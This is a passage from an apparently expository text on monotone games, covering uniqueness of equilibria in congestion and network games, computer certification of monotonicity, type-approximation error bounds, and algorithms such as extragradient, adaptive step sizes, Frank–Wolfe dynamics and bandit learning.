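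In this case the aggregates are still unique. Each player decides about the two roads separately, so we can treat the player as two players, one for each road, with different weights. We cannot do this when a player's uses of the roads are linked.

To see what can then happen, we replace each of the three hauliers from the previous section with a large group of small firms that take the loads as given. Each group has 1 unit of traffic in total, its own direct road, and a detour that uses the other two roads. Extra traffic causes delay on road 1, raises the toll on road 2 and makes the ride bumpier on road 3. Group 1 carries fresh food, group 2 pays its tolls in full while the others get most of theirs refunded, and group 3 carries glass, so each group is most sensitive to traffic on its own direct road. A group's unit cost at load X is 4X on its direct road and 1.5 + X on each of the others.

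If every group diverts a share w of its traffic, each road carries 1 + w. The direct road then costs 4 + 4w and the detour 5 + 2w.

| Share diverted | Direct road | Detour | Does any firm want to switch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | no |
| 1/4 | 5 | 5.5 | yes, back to the direct road |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | no |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | no |

There are at least three equilibria, and in the worst of them everyone's cost is 7 instead of 4. With common unit costs, as in the original game, price-takers would never divert. Here, firms that divert put more traffic on the other groups' direct roads, where it does the most harm, so those groups divert too.

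No positive weights make this game monotone, because the equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set and positive weights do not change the equilibria. Here, diverting nothing and diverting 1/2 are both equilibria, but diverting 1/4, which lies halfway between them, is not.

### Players who respond to their neighbours

In a network game, each player has their own aggregate, a weighted sum of other players' actions:

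z_i = Σ_j G_ij x_j.

G_ij measures the influence of player j on player i, and G_ii = 0. In the linear-quadratic version, each player chooses a number x_i ≥ 0 and has the cost

x_i²/2 + κx_i z_i − b_i x_i.

When κ is positive, the actions are substitutes, so a player wants to do less when their neighbours do more. For example, if neighbours lend each other tools, each needs to buy fewer when the others have many.

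The marginal cost of player i is x_i + κz_i − b_i. For a change d in the profile, the monotone expression is therefore

|d|² + κ⟨Gd, d⟩.

Suppose influence is mutual, so G is symmetric. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of G. Then ⟨Gd, d⟩ is at least λ|d|², with equality when d is an eigenvector for λ. The eigenvalues add to zero because the diagonal of G is zero, so λ is negative unless there are no links. The game is strongly monotone exactly when κ|λ| < 1, with modulus 1 − κ|λ|.

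In a star with four leaves, one player at the centre is linked to four others, who are not linked to each other. The smallest eigenvalue of this network is −2, and in its eigenvector the centre does 2 less and each leaf does 1 more. With κ = 0.4 the modulus is 0.2, so there is exactly one equilibrium. With κ = 0.6 the expression is −0.2 times the squared distance in this direction, so the game is not monotone.

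Whether there are then several equilibria depends on the b_i. If b_i = 1 for everyone and κ = 0.6, the only equilibrium is the one in which the leaves choose 1 and the centre chooses 0. If the centre's b_i is 2, there are three:

- the centre chooses 2 and the leaves choose 0;
- the centre chooses 0 and the leaves choose 1;
- the centre chooses about 0.91 and the leaves about 0.45.

With κ = 0.4 and the same b_i, the centre chooses about 1.11 and each leaf about 0.56, and this is the only equilibrium.

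If κ is negative, the actions are complements, and the largest eigenvalue of G, rather than the smallest, determines whether the game is strongly monotone. In a complete network of five players, where everyone is linked to everyone else, the eigenvalues are 4 and −1, so the game is strongly monotone for κ between −1/4 and 1. At κ = −1/4 and b_i = 0, every player wants to match the average of the other four, so every profile in which all players choose the same number is an equilibrium.

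### Three conditions on the network

*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) extends this analysis to non-quadratic costs, actions with several components and one-sided influence. Let κ₁ be the smallest curvature of any player's cost in their own action, and κ₂ the largest effect of a player's neighbour aggregate on their marginal cost. Each of the paper's three conditions requires κ₁ to be greater than κ₂ times a different measure of the network. The measures are the spectral norm (the largest factor by which G can lengthen a vector), the largest row sum (the total influence on the most influenced player) and, for symmetric networks, the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue.

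| Measure | Star, mutual influence | Star, only the centre has influence | Complete network | What the condition guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 2 | 4 | strong monotonicity and exactly one equilibrium |
| Largest row sum | 4 | 1 | 4 | exactly one equilibrium, but not monotonicity |
| Size of the smallest eigenvalue | 2 | does not apply | 1 | nothing without a further assumption |

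The numbers are for five players. For a symmetric network, the smallest eigenvalue gives the weakest requirement, but Parise and Ozdaglar need further assumptions to use it. The game is strongly monotone if neighbours' actions affect all players' marginal costs in the same way and the actions are substitutes. If the strength of the effect differs between players, there is still exactly one equilibrium, provided each player chooses a single number and the strength has a positive lower bound across players. Parise and Ozdaglar leave open whether this extends to actions with several components.

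The row-sum condition guarantees uniqueness without monotonicity because the proof considers one player at a time. Suppose there were two equilibria, x and y, and let i be the player whose action differs most between them, by a distance m. The player's own change contributes at least κ₁m² to ⟨F_i(x) − F_i(y), x_i − y_i⟩. The neighbours' actions differ by at most m each, so they can reduce the product by at most κ₂m² times the row sum. Under the row-sum condition this reduction is smaller than κ₁m², so the product is positive, but at two equilibria it cannot be positive for any player. The argument fails with a shared limit because the players' equilibrium conditions no longer hold separately.

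For one-sided networks, this condition often covers stronger interactions. In an example from Parise and Ozdaglar, a trendsetter influences the others much more than they influence each other. With complements, the spectral norm guarantees one equilibrium for interaction strengths up to 0.57, while the row sum guarantees one for strengths up to 0.83. In another example, a centre influences five leaves with strength 0.9 and nobody influences the centre. The game just fails to be monotone, with a smallest eigenvalue of about −0.006, but it has only one equilibrium, since the centre's choice does not depend on anyone and the leaves respond to it. Giving the centre twice the weight of a leaf makes the game strongly monotone.

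Parise and Ozdaglar also describe a game that can have several equilibria. Two competitors choose efforts between 1 and 5, and each one's best response to the other's effort z is 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5. A player tries harder as the other does, but becomes discouraged once the other's effort exceeds 2.5. The row-sum condition guarantees a single equilibrium for γ < 0.2, but the equilibrium is in fact unique up to γ ≈ 0.487, and both players make the same effort in it. Above that there are two more equilibria, in which one competitor works harder than the other. At γ = 1 the symmetric equilibrium is about (4.24, 4.24), and the other two are (1, 5) and (5, 1). The midpoint of those two, (3, 3), is not an equilibrium, so no weights make this game monotone.

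Strong monotonicity also limits how far an equilibrium moves when the costs change. In the star with κ = 0.4, changing the b_i by a total distance of 0.1 moves the equilibrium by at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Parise and Ozdaglar prove a similar bound for the equilibria that the row-sum condition covers.

### When the links differ in strength

Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, states a simpler result for substitutes. It assumes that links are mutual and either present or absent, that own curvature is at least κ₁, and that no neighbour's effect on a player's marginal cost exceeds κ₂. Under these assumptions, the game is strongly monotone and has exactly one equilibrium if the network's smallest eigenvalue is smaller in absolute value than κ₁/κ₂. Melo considers the result easier to apply than Rosen's theorem in one respect, since it doesn't require finding weights.

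A ten-player example by Parise and Ozdaglar contradicts the claim about monotonicity. The network is complete and own curvature is 1. Nine players respond to the others with strength 0.1, and the tenth responds with strength 0.9. Melo's condition holds because 1 < 1/0.9. But if the nine each do 1 more and the tenth does 4 less, marginal cost rises by 1.4 for each of the nine and by 4.1 for the tenth. The monotone expression is then 9 · 1.4 − 4 · 4.1 = −3.8, which is negative, so the game is not monotone. Dividing each player's cost by that player's response strength makes the game strongly monotone, so this game does need Rosen's weights.

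The claim of a single equilibrium can also fail if a player responds to some neighbours more than to others. An example is the star with κ = 0.6 and added links of strength 0.01 between the leaves. The network is now complete, so its smallest eigenvalue is −1, and Melo's condition holds because 1 < 1/0.6. But if b_i is 2 for the centre and 1 for the leaves, there is still an equilibrium in which only the centre is active and another in which only the leaves are. The proof treats the weak links as if they could only help, but weakening the links between the leaves moves the smallest eigenvalue from −1 towards −2. The theorem is correct if all links have the same strength. For mutual links of unequal but constant strength, one can use the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of strengths. Melo's result for complements does not have this problem, because weakening a link never raises the largest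 eigenvalue.

### Checking a game by computer

For a game with no helpful structure, one can apply the eigenvalue test for c to the stacked gradient F instead. Let S(x) be the symmetric part of its matrix of partial derivatives at the profile x. If the profiles include a small ball, so that changes in every direction are possible, the game is monotone exactly when

⟨S(x)y, y⟩ ≥ 0 for every profile x and every vector y.

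If a player's actions must add up to a fixed total, one action should first be written in terms of the others, so that the test covers only changes that preserve the total.

When all costs are quadratic, S is the same matrix everywhere, and its smallest eigenvalue shows whether the game is monotone. Otherwise there are infinitely many matrices to check. If S has a negative eigenvalue at any point inside the set of profiles, the game is not monotone, but no number of successful spot checks proves that it is. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* that deciding whether a game is monotone is NP-hard for polynomial payoffs of degree three or more in a player's own action, so no algorithm is fast on all such games unless P = NP.

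They propose to look for a certificate instead, a formula from which one can see that the expression is never negative. Suppose two players have the costs x₁(x₁ + x₂)² and x₂(x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1. Working out the derivatives gives

⟨S(x)y, y⟩ = x₁(6y₁² + 6y₁y₂ + 4y₂²) + x₂(4y₁² + 6y₁y₂ + 6y₂²).

The first bracket equals 6(y₁ + y₂/2)² + 2.5y₂², and the second is the same with y₁ and y₂ exchanged. Both are sums of squares, and x₁ and x₂ are nonnegative, so the game is monotone.

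A computer can search for such formulas by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. Using polynomials up to a chosen degree, it finds the largest lower bound it can prove on the eigenvalues of S. If the bound is zero or positive, the game is monotone. If it is negative, the game may still be monotone, and one can try a higher degree. Leon and colleagues show that, under a standard technical condition on the action sets, the bounds never get worse as the degree rises and they approach the true minimum. If S is positive definite at every profile, some finite degree is enough to prove that the game is monotone, although it may be too high to be practical.

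They also show that almost all monotone polynomial games satisfy this last condition, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero among all games of the same degree. Many games of interest are nevertheless exceptions. For example, S is zero everywhere in a zero-sum game whose payoff is linear in each player's action. The certificate is trivial in that case, but other exceptions may have no certificate of any finite degree.

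The method can also find a certified monotone game close to a given one. Leon and colleagues apply this to a zero-sum game with a forgetful player, who cannot tell some positions apart. The forgetful player's payoff is

10x₁x₂ + 2x₁y + 2x₂y − 6x₁ − 6x₂ − 2y + 1,

where x₁ and x₂ are this player's probabilities and y is the opponent's. The game has no equilibrium, and the term 10x₁x₂ is what prevents it from being monotone. The program returns

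−8x₁y − 8x₂y − 16x₁ − 16x₂ − 12y − 9,

in which every coefficient is lower by 10. Removing only the term 10x₁x₂ would have been enough. Both games count as equally close, because the program measures distance by the largest change in any coefficient. A modeller who wants to keep the players' incentives mostly intact should use a measure that also counts the smaller changes.

On a laptop, the search took about 0.05 seconds for a two-player game of degree four, but 37.5 seconds for one of degree eight with 168 possible terms in each payoff. Leon and colleagues cite an estimate that problems of degree four or six are limited to roughly a dozen variables. Directly testing a game with thousands of players is therefore infeasible, but the proof for a common monotone c and concave utilities covers any number of players.

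The test also uses equal weights, so it would reject a game with finitely many players whose costs differ only in scale. The program could search for Rosen's weights at the same time. For fixed x and y, the weighted expression is linear in the weights, so the search would still be a semidefinite program.

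## Computing the equilibrium and bounding the error

The examples so far could be solved by hand, but most games need a computer, which can handle only finitely many numbers. For a continuum game, we therefore first approximate the game by one with finitely many types of player, then solve the smaller game's variational inequality iteratively. Strong monotonicity bounds the error at both stages.

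### From infinitely many types to finitely many

Jacquot and Wan divide the players into I groups and give all members of a group the same action set and cost function. If the players' characteristics change continuously with θ, apart from finitely many jumps, they cut the interval from 0 to 1 into equal pieces, add a cut at every jump, and let the player in the middle of each piece stand for the others. If a few parameters describe each player, they cut the range of each parameter instead. Cutting the ranges of three parameters into ten steps each gives up to 1,000 groups, and every further parameter multiplies that number by ten.

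Two numbers measure how closely the smaller game approximates the original. The first, δ, is the largest distance between a player's action set and its replacement. The distance between two sets is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other. The second, d, is the largest difference between a player's gradient and its replacement at the same action and aggregate.

Let x* be an equilibrium of the original game, and let x̂ be an equilibrium of the smaller game in which all players of a type act alike. Jacquot and Wan's Theorem 3.1 bounds the distance between them. Suppose there is no shared limit, all actions have length at most R and all gradients have length at most B. If the original game is aggregatively strongly monotone with modulus β, their proof gives

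β |X̂ − X*|² ≤ 2Bδ + 2Rd + 2δd.

If the game is strongly monotone with modulus α, the same bound holds for α ∫ |x̂_θ − x*_θ|² dθ, so the theorem also bounds the error in the individual actions. The published version has slightly larger constants in place of the last term.

The proof writes the monotone expression D(x*, x̂) as the sum of

∫ ⟨g_x*(θ), x*_θ − x̂_θ⟩ dθ and ∫ ⟨g_x̂(θ), x̂_θ − x*_θ⟩ dθ.

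The profile x̂ may not be feasible in the original game, but some feasible profile lies within δ of it. Applying the variational inequality at x* to that profile bounds the first integral by Bδ. In the second integral, replacing the gradients by those of the smaller game changes the result by at most d(2R + δ). All members of a group then have the same gradient, so the integral depends on x* only through each group's average action. This average lies within δ of the type's action set because the set is convex, and the variational inequality at x̂ bounds what remains by (B + d)δ. Adding these bounds gives an upper bound on D(x*, x̂), which strong monotonicity turns into a bound on the distance.

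A shared limit makes the first step harder, because moving each player to their own nearest allowed action may break the limit. Jacquot and Wan assume that some profile keeps all players at least a fixed distance from the edges of their action sets, and they mix the whole original profile with that one. The smaller this distance, the larger the constant in the bound. In the electricity example, households with almost no flexible energy cannot keep such a distance, so the theorem does not cover the cap on peak use.

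### Why the proof needs a strong condition

Strict monotonicity by itself gives no positive lower bound on D for profiles a given distance apart. With finitely many players, we can use compactness instead. A subsequence of the approximate equilibria converges, and D is zero between its limit and x*, so the limit is x*.

With a continuum of players, the subsequence may converge only weakly, and D need not converge with it. For example, with private utility −x²/2 and no shared cost, the alternating profiles of zeros and ones from the existence proof converge weakly to the profile in which everyone plays 1/2, but D between each of them and that profile is 1/4.

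For costs of the form ⟨x, c(X)⟩ − u(x), the aggregates converge even without a strong condition. The upper bound on D(x*, x̂) does not use any modulus, so D goes to zero as the approximation improves. Both parts of D are nonnegative, so the shared part also goes to zero. Since the aggregates have only T coordinates, the usual compactness argument then shows that X̂ tends to X* if c is continuous and strictly monotone. However, the guaranteed rate of convergence can be slower. For example, when c(X) = X³ and X* = 0, the argument bounds only the fourth power of the error.

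### The electricity example with I types

Let the I groups be equally large and in increasing order of flexible energy, and give every household the largest energy in its group. Group i then has 20i/I kWh per household, and the average is 10(1 + 1/I) instead of 10. All households face the same prices, so the unit costs are again equal in equilibrium and the averages are

7.5(1 + 1/I) kWh off-peak and 2.5(1 + 1/I) kWh at peak.

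Both are too large by the factor 1 + 1/I. The distance from the true aggregate is √(7.5² + 2.5²)/I, or about 7.9/I.

For the theorem's bound, β = 1 and d = 0, since only the action sets change. The gradient is largest when everyone uses peak electricity, where it equals (0, 30), so B = 30. The action sets differ by at most 20/I kWh, so the squared error is at most 2 · 30 · 20/I = 1,200/I.

| Types | True error (kWh) | Bound (kWh) |
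| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.79 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 3.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 1.10 |

With ten types the bound is too large to be useful, because the average household has only 10 kWh to place. The bound would require 1,920 types to guarantee the accuracy that ten already achieve.

The true error shrinks like 1/I and the bound only like 1/√I, because the proof bounds the two integrals separately. With ten types, the integrals are −7.5 and 8.25, which almost cancel and leave D = 0.75. The proof bounds the size of each by Bδ = 60, so its bound on D is 120. In general the integrals are −75/I and 75/I + 75/I², so D shrinks like 1/I² while the bound on it shrinks like 1/I. Taking square roots gives 1/I for the error and 1/√I for its bound.

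No proof could remove the square root for all games. Suppose each player has private utility −|x|²/2 and must choose a point x on the segment in the plane from (1, −0.1) to (1, 0.1). The best choice is (1, 0), the point closest to the origin. Moving the upper end of the segment to (0.98, 0.1) changes the action set by only 0.02, but the best choice moves by about 0.1. If the segment is a tenth as long and the change is a hundredth as large, the best choice moves by about 0.01, a tenth as far.

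The error also depends on which household represents each type. If each type gets the energy of the household in the middle of its group, the average is exactly 10 kWh and the aggregate is correct even with a single type. Jacquot and Wan use the largest energy so that there is an error to measure. The direct calculation still works with the peak cap of 2 kWh, where the theorem does not apply. Ten types with the largest energies would then give averages of (9, 2) instead of (8, 2).

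The same idea can speed up the calculation for a large but finite game. *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players* merges many players into a few populations and ignores each player's own effect on the cost. In a test with electric vehicles, limits on the total load and tariffs that change rate at thresholds, this approximation made the computation six times faster, with a relative error below 2 per cent.

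### The projection method

The smaller game has a finite-dimensional variational inequality. The simplest way to solve it repeats the step from the existence proof, now with a step size γ > 0:

x_{k+1} = P(x_k − γF(x_k)).

Here P is again the projection onto the allowed profiles. Players can take this step separately unless they share a limit, in which case somebody has to project the whole profile at once.

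Suppose F is strongly monotone with modulus α and Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. Projection never increases distances, so after one step from x and one from y, the squared distance between the results is at most

|x − y|² − 2γ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ + γ²|F(x) − F(y)|² ≤ (1 − 2γα + γ²L²)|x − y|².

If y is the equilibrium, it stays where it is. Every step therefore multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most

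q = √(1 − 2γα + γ²L²),

which is below 1 if γ is less than 2α/L². The best choice in this formula is γ = α/L², with q = √(1 − α²/L²). The factor also tells us when to stop. If a step from x has length s, then x is at most s/(1 − q) from the equilibrium.

In the two-firm market, the stacked gradient for Nash players has α = 2 and L = 4, so γ = 1/8 and q ≈ 0.87. If both firms start at zero output, they produce 1.5 units after one step, then 2.25, then 2.625. Each step halves the distance to the equilibrium output of 3, which is faster than the formula guarantees.

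The electricity example is not strongly monotone, but plain projection still finds its aggregate. Without private utilities, every player's gradient is c(X). If c is strongly monotone with modulus β and Lipschitz continuous with constant L, then

⟨c(X) − c(X*), X − X*⟩ ≥ β|X − X*|² ≥ (β/L²)|c(X) − c(X*)|².

Substituting this into the calculation above shows that each step lowers the squared distance to any equilibrium by at least γ(2β/L² − γ)|c(X) − c(X*)|². These reductions cannot add up to more than the initial squared distance, so c(X) tends to c(X*) and X tends to X*. With β = 1 and L = 3, any step size below 2/9 works. Suppose γ = 0.2 and every household starts with an even split. In the first step, each household moves 1 kWh from peak to off-peak, or its whole peak load if that is smaller. The averages go from (5, 5) to (5.95, 4.05).

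### A mapping that defeats plain projection

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that the projection method converges. For the quarter turn F(x) = (x₂, −x₁) on the whole plane, F(x) is perpendicular to x and has the same length, so by Pythagoras x − γF(x) is √(1 + γ²) times as long as x. Each step therefore moves farther from the equilibrium at the origin, however small γ is, and the path spirals outward.

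Korpelevich's extragradient method avoids this by taking a trial step first and then using the gradient found there:

y = P(x − γF(x)), followed by x⁺ = P(x − γF(y)).

On the quarter turn, applying F twice reverses a vector, so

x⁺ = x − γF(x − γF(x)) = (1 − γ²)x − γF(x).

The two terms are perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is (1 − γ²)² + γ² = 1 − γ² + γ⁴ times that of x. Each step therefore multiplies the length by √(1 − γ² + γ⁴), which is below 1 for every γ between 0 and 1, so the path spirals inward.

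| Step size γ | Plain projection: distance after ten steps, starting from 1 | Extragradient: distance after ten steps, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 7.34 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 |

The method works for every monotone F with Lipschitz constant L that has an equilibrium x*, provided γ < 1/L. Without restrictions on the actions, the proof is short. Minty's inequality gives ⟨F(y), y − x*⟩ ≥ 0 at the trial point, and since x − y = γF(x),

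|x⁺ − x*|² ≤ |x − x*|² − 2γ²⟨F(y), F(x)⟩ + γ²|F(y)|²
= |x − x*|² − γ²|F(x)|² + γ²|F(x) − F(y)|²
≤ |x − x*|² − γ²(1 − γ²L²)|F(x)|².

The distance to x* therefore shrinks until F(x) is zero. On the quarter turn, where L = 1, all of these inequalities are equalities. This proof does not work for plain projection, which uses the gradient at x itself. Monotonicity guarantees only that a step against this gradient does not initially lead away from x*. The step may be perpendicular to the direction of x*, as it is on the quarter turn.

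### Step sizes without a known constant

The extragradient method evaluates F twice per step and needs to know L. A cheaper alternative evaluates F once and reuses the previous value:

x_{k+1} = P(x_k − γ[F(x_k) + r(F(x_k) − F(x_{k−1}))]).

With r = 0, this is plain projection. Ou, Themelis and Latafat (2026) prove in *An Adaptive Linesearch-free Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities under Local Lipschitz* that for monotone, Lipschitz continuous F the method converges for every r above 1/2 if γ is small enough. This threshold cannot be lowered, because with r at or below 1/2 the method fails on the quarter turn for every step size.

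Their adaptive version also does without L. It estimates the constant from the last two profiles,

L_k = |F(x_k) − F(x_{k−1})| / |x_k − x_{k−1}|,

and for r = 2 uses the next step size

γ_{k+1} = min{ γ_k √(1/2 + γ_k/γ_{k−1}), 1/(5L_k) }.

The second term shortens the steps where F changes quickly, and the first limits how fast they can grow again. The update then also multiplies the difference of the two F values by γ_{k+1}/γ_k. F must be monotone and the problem must have a solution, but F needs a Lipschitz constant only on each bounded set.

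This matters for Cournot competition, where the demand curve is often very steep at low output. Ou and colleagues tested a market of 1,000 firms in which the price is proportional to Q^(−1/η), where Q is total output and η is 1.1 or 1.5. This price curve becomes arbitrarily steep near Q = 0, so methods with a fixed step size have no guarantee there. The variant with r = 1 beat an earlier adaptive method. In markets with linear demand and 10 or 100 firms, the new methods needed fewer evaluations of F than all the others, including extragradient, even though the fixed-step methods were given L and ran at 90 per cent of their largest permitted step.

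The residual measures how far a profile is from satisfying the variational inequality. After k steps, the smallest squared residual so far is at most a constant divided by k, so a residual ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many steps. If the game is strongly monotone with modulus α, a profile with residual r₀ is within r₀/α of the equilibrium. In a game that is only monotone, a small residual gives no such bound on the distance.

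### Frank–Wolfe dynamics

Drivers and electricity users do not usually take projected gradient steps. A household might instead look at current marginal costs, work out which schedule would be cheapest if they stayed the same, and shift part of the way towards it. The Frank–Wolfe method does exactly this. In its pure form the target can jump, because all of a household's energy goes to the cheaper period as soon as the costs differ. Harks therefore adds a small quadratic term. At the profile x, the target B(x) minimizes

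⟨F(x), y⟩ + η|y|²/2

over all profiles y, and x moves towards it continuously at the rate B(x) − x.

The players converge to a solution of the variational inequality for F(x) + ηx, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium. If F is strongly monotone with modulus α, adding the variational inequalities for the limit and the Nash equilibrium x* shows that they are at most η|x*|/(α + η) apart. In the two-firm market with η = 0.1, this bound is 0.20. The firms converge to about 2.93 units each, a distance of 0.10 from the equilibrium (3, 3).

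If F is monotone and has continuous derivatives, the players reach the unique resting point from any starting profile. To prove this, Harks considers how much the players could still lower the expression above by moving from x to B(x). Moving reduces this possible gain at a rate of at least η|B(x) − x|². The marginal costs also change as the players move, but in a monotone game this change cannot increase the gain. The gain therefore falls until x = B(x).

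By Harks's theorem, the curvature bound on the unit costs that determines whether every n-player congestion game with such costs is monotone also determines whether these dynamics are stable. If every cost in a class closed under positive affine transformations satisfies the bound, the dynamics converge from every starting profile, in every n-player game with these costs and for every η > 0. If one cost in the class violates it, some game with these costs has a locally unstable resting point, which the players can drift away from after an arbitrarily small disturbance.

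With three players, polynomial costs of degree six are again enough for this. Harks gives an example with unit cost 0.822 + s⁶/6 and η = 0.03, in which each player puts 98 per cent of their demand on their own resource and 1 per cent on each of the other two. If all three shift slightly more to the others' resources, the deviation initially grows at about 7.9 per unit of time. The three hauliers' game behaves similarly near its middle equilibrium, where each diverts about 2 per cent. If η is small, the hauliers end up diverting about 8 per cent when all three start slightly above this equilibrium, and stop diverting when they start slightly below it.

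The instability depends on the action sets as well as the costs. When all players divide a fixed demand over the same parallel links, every resting point where they all use every link is locally stable, even if the costs violate the bound. A designer who controls the costs but does not know the players' action sets cannot rely on this exception.

The theorem is about continuous movement, and players who adjust in discrete steps may still overshoot. On the quarter turn, the continuous dynamics spiral inward. If the players instead move a fraction h of the way to the target at each step, then near the origin each step multiplies their squared distance from it by (1 − h)² + h²/η². The distance shrinks only if h < 2η²/(1 + η²), which is about 0.02 for η = 0.1.

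### Learning from payoffs alone

All these methods need gradients. A household may see only its bill, without knowing how the price depends on total use or what anybody else did. It can still estimate its gradient by varying its own action at random. Suppose a player intends to choose μ but actually chooses x from a normal distribution around μ with standard deviation σ, and then observes the cost J. The quantity

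J · (x − μ)/σ²

equals, on average, the gradient of the player's cost after averaging over everybody's random variations. If higher actions tend to cost more, the positive deviations get more weight and the average is positive.

The estimate is very noisy. With a cost of about 10 and σ = 0.1, its typical size is 100, even if the true gradient is 1. Getting the noise down to 1 takes about 10,000 observations, during which the other players change their actions. A larger σ reduces the noise but blurs the cost function.

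Plain steps would spiral outward on the quarter turn even with exact gradients, and an extragradient step would require all players to coordinate their trial steps. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour instead add a term εμ to each player's estimated gradient, which makes the game strongly monotone with modulus ε, and let ε go slowly to zero. On the quarter turn with exact gradients, a step of size γ then moves inward if γ < 2ε/(1 + ε²), so the step size must shrink faster than ε. They prove that if the game is monotone and has an equilibrium, the intended actions converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Earlier payoff-based methods needed strong monotonicity or a potential.

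Convergence can be extremely slow. In the example schedule, ε is t^(−1/27) after t rounds, so it is still 0.6 after a million rounds and takes 10²⁷ rounds to reach 0.1. The theorem's conditions allow ε to shrink almost as fast as t^(−1/6), which reaches 0.1 after about a million rounds. The theorem also assumes that costs grow no faster than linearly, which excludes even the two-firm market, where costs are quadratic. The random variations may take players outside their action sets.

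Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, remove these last two restrictions for bounded action sets. Each player projects the random action onto the action set before playing it, and keeps the intended action slightly inside the set's boundary. The played actions converge to the equilibrium closest to the origin. For example, if two players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and have the costs x₁x₂ + x₁²/2 and x₁x₂ + x₂²/2, every profile (a, −a) is an equilibrium, and the players learn (0, 0). The method is also no-regret: in the long run, a player's average cost is no higher than that of the best single action against what the others did. They bound how fast the regret falls but say the bound may not be tight. The players need no information about each other's costs or actions, but they must all follow the same schedules for ε, the step size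 and the random variations.
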